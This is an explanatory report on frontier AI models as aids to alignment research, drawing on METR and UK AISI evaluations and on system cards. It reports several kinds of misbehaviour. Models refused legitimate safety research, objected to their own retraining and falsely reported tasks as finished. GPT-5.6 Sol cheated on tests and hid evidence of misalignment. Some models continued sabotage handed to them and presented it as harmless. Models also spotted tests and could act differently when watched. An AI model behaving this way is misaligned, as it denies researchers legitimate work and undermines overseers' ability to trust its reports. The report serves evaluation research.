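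OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) is mainly about office and software work. OpenAI describes Astra filling out forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, testing software and analysing scientific data. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. An alignment researcher could use help with data and graphs, but so could any other scientist, and OSWorld 2.0 doesn't measure whether Astra would notice a faulty grader.

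Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected it to expand its account of the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings, and clarified which tests it had built after training the model. A researcher who uses Astra as a grader should be similarly cautious about a setting that nobody has tested.

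Most of the outside tests here come from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). METR's dated list of evaluations runs from GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. AISI has tested whether models will help with safety research or sabotage it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models and GPT-5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers later Claude models.

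Google's models are missing from much of this record. Neither AISI study tested a Gemini model, and METR's list has no separate report on one, although METR has worked with Google DeepMind on pilot risk assessments. The best evidence on Gemini as an alignment tool comes from Anthropic, a competitor, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an auditor in Petri in 2025.

In the table below, a dash leaves a point open. It doesn't mean that the laboratory reported nothing.

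| Release | Date | Reported use in alignment work | Relevant test and result | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Helping people evaluate AI outputs | No measurement of this use on the launch page | – |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | – | General autonomous abilities | METR |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – | Made code that trains a small model about 3 times faster | Anthropic |
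| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Auditor in Petri | Confused itself with the tested model in about 10% of conversations | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Judge in Petri | Rarely if ever refused simulated safety research | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Debugging evaluation software, running research agents | Agents scored 0.97 on weak-to-strong training, two people 0.23 | Anthropic |
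| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | Almost never refused simulated safety research | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Running research agents | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap on ten failures, but experts rejected two open-ended papers | Anthropic, then Kirgis and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | Would not enable fully automated AI research | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | Fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
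| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | General autonomous abilities | METR |

The clearest scores on alignment research are for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Both come from separate studies that Anthropic published after releasing the models, so someone choosing a model on launch day would not have had them.

### What the AI research thresholds measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out how each company will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Both list AI research among these abilities. A model that helps build its successors could speed up development so much that safety work can't keep pace.

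The GPT-4 system card describes acceleration as the risk that releasing the model would start a race between companies, weaken safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, such as its timing, would affect this risk. The forecasters considered the launch's effect on other companies, not research that GPT-4 might do itself.

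Evaluators now look at what a model can do inside the company developing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* defines AI research acceleration as how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities. METR assesses a developer's alignment problems separately.

Alignment researchers can learn little from a threshold decision, as the case of Claude Opus 4.8 shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and serious misalignment, and concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Agents running on Opus 4.8 found training methods for ten alignment failures, but experts rejected the open-ended papers written by other agents running on the same model. Researchers could not have predicted either result from the conclusion about the frontier.

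Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, similarly compares the model with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time. This is a sensible way to assess risk, since a model no more capable than one Anthropic has already assessed probably adds little danger. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at grading or more willing to assist.

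A model that crossed one of the thresholds would probably be very good at empirical alignment research, which relies on the same engineering skills. It might still refuse the work, do it dishonestly, or be unable to judge which questions matter. A model below the thresholds could be anything from useless to excellent. For example, a model that makes ten alignment researchers 1.5 times as productive lets them do the work of 15, which is a large benefit even though the model is nowhere near replacing them.

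A model that is useful for alignment research cannot necessarily do research on its own. GPT-4's ability to grade thousands of answers with a rubric in 2023 did not mean that it could run a research project. But if a model can carry out long alignment experiments by itself, a company should treat that as a warning that it may be able to carry out capabilities experiments too.

The thresholds also make a weak result good news for a company arguing that its model can't automate research, though the same result would disappoint the researcher with the shop. She should check how good the evidence is, since a poor test can miss an ability that would be useful to her.

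METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey was small, its response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to rely on. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

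METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Such partial speedups matter most to anyone looking for a tool today. A model that saves an alignment team one day a month and a model that doubles the team's output would both fall below a threshold for full automation.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, a test can't show which one is better. This is a problem both for readers worried about acceleration and for those who want a research assistant.

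### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) shows how hard it has become to get a usable estimate of a model's abilities. METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which Sol cheated, which it did more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task Sol used an exploit to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

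| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach "Critical", the framework's threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

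Sol did poorly in July on the open research question that Kirgis and colleagues set, which is consistent with this judgement, but a single project isn't enough to confirm it.

The cheating may matter more to an alignment researcher than the judgement, because a training method that gets its score from hidden answers is useless to her. METR also noted cases in which Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported attempts by one copy of the model to tell another to hide evidence of misalignment.

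METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI can detect cheating, METR reasoned, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. Training on Sol's chain of thought would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions, and OpenAI did not do this. But if the next model appears to cheat much less, METR may become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, a researcher comparing the two models would find it hard to decide which one to trust.

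METR disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

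Other outside review also depends on the companies. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

### Claude models that declined safety research

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model working inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found that a model can be capable enough for alignment research and still refuse to do it. AISI first shared some of the results in November 2025.

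They modified Petri to imitate Claude Code inside Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 played the users and made up the results of the tested model's actions. Each scenario combined four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself or making it better at mathematics
- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the model being changed was the tested model itself
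- whether the tested model worked with a user or alone

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all the ones the researchers read were false alarms. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did.

The purpose of the research affected refusals the most. The two models refused far more often when the aim was related to safety than when it was an ordinary improvement such as better mathematics. Telling a model that it was the one to be changed had no overall effect on refusals. Letting the early Opus 4.5 reason first reduced refusals somewhat. It sometimes considered refusing, then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications and should just do the task.

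The models sometimes objected to the aim, for example by defending a model's self-preservation or its freedom to report wrongdoing. In other cases they objected to taking part in their own training without human approval, or to making changes that would directly affect a public model. Sometimes they offered advice but would not make the change.

Some of these objections are reasonable. A company might want a model to stop and ask for approval before it edits the training data for its own successor. An open refusal is also much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done. But the models also refused work that people had good reason to give them, which is a problem for research.

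#### How common the refusals were

The study doesn't show how often these models refused ordinary safety work. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related aims partly because earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 suggested that these aims would produce unusual behaviour. In the main scenarios, the model playing the user was also told to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a mathematics project into one on giving pupils their homework answers instead of teaching them. Removing this pressure reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for the early Opus 4.5, so the pressure can't fully explain the refusals.

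The models may also have refused partly because they treated the requests as possible tricks. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5.

But refusals also happened outside artificial tests, in AISI's own work, though Souly and colleagues describe such cases as rare. A researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 in a chat window to help format some text that described the study's scenarios. It refused on the grounds that the research involved deception or measured harmful abilities. Another researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that a test would look like real use to the models being tested. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models, and agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. The early Opus 4.5 refused even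 with the explanation.

#### Why refusal makes a poor tool

Alignment research often involves work that looks bad out of context. For example, a researcher may need examples of soft lies to test her grader, and may have to train one copy of a model in a way that could teach it to lie. An assistant that avoids anything to do with deception can't help with either task, even if it codes well.

Refusals could also make a general model help capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose an assistant is equally skilled at both and doubles a researcher's speed on every task it accepts. If it refuses tasks that make up 40% of an alignment researcher's hours, her overall speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/2), or about 1.43. If it refuses only 2% for a capabilities researcher working on mathematics scores, his speed-up is 1 / (0.02 + 0.98/2), or about 1.96.

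Even rare refusals add up for agents. An agent with an independent 5% chance of refusing each step of a 20-step project will finish without a refusal only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). When Souly and colleagues had the models work alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often reported the task as finished without having attempted it, though they occasionally began the work after two or three automatic reminders.

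A grader that sometimes refuses can also distort a result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are lies, and the grader declines to judge the 100 worst lies because they are manipulative. If the script drops those replies, the measured rate of lying will be 200 out of 900, or 22% instead of 30%.

### Later models and a different concern

In its next round of tests, UK AISI used an improved set of 297 scenarios to evaluate early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Refusals to help with safety research had been more common in the previous round, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. None of the four models started to sabotage the research on its own.

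The scenarios had changed between the two rounds, and every model worked alone in the second, so the difference doesn't precisely measure improvement. But the difference was large, and it is good for researchers. Anyone who still describes Claude models as unwilling to do safety research is relying on results from 2025 models.

AISI added a test in which a model takes over work that another model has begun to sabotage. The other model produces a realistic sabotage attempt, which the evaluators cut off partway through and present to the tested model as its own earlier work. A good assistant would point out the problem and correct it.

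| Model | How often it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Never |

When Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why the rates differ. The situation is artificial because somebody else's model had to start the sabotage. AISI treats it as less direct evidence than the tests in which models begin with a task that contains no earlier sabotage.

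Agents in a research team pass work to each other. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, agents could read one another's code on a shared forum. If one agent had deliberately written a grader that ignored soft lies, the next would need to notice and report it. An assistant that accepts a task and continues a spoiled experiment without telling the researcher could invalidate her result, which is worse than the day's delay caused by a refusal.

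All the models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. They may therefore behave differently in a real laboratory, so the low refusal rate and the absence of sabotage may not carry over.

There is less evidence on refusals for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, based on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to break the model. These improvements may not carry over to alignment research, where harmless requests can look unsafe, such as a request for 50 soft lies to test a grader.

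In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, according to a Financial Times report recounted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision caused concern within the British government and at AISI, which had worked with Anthropic on earlier models.
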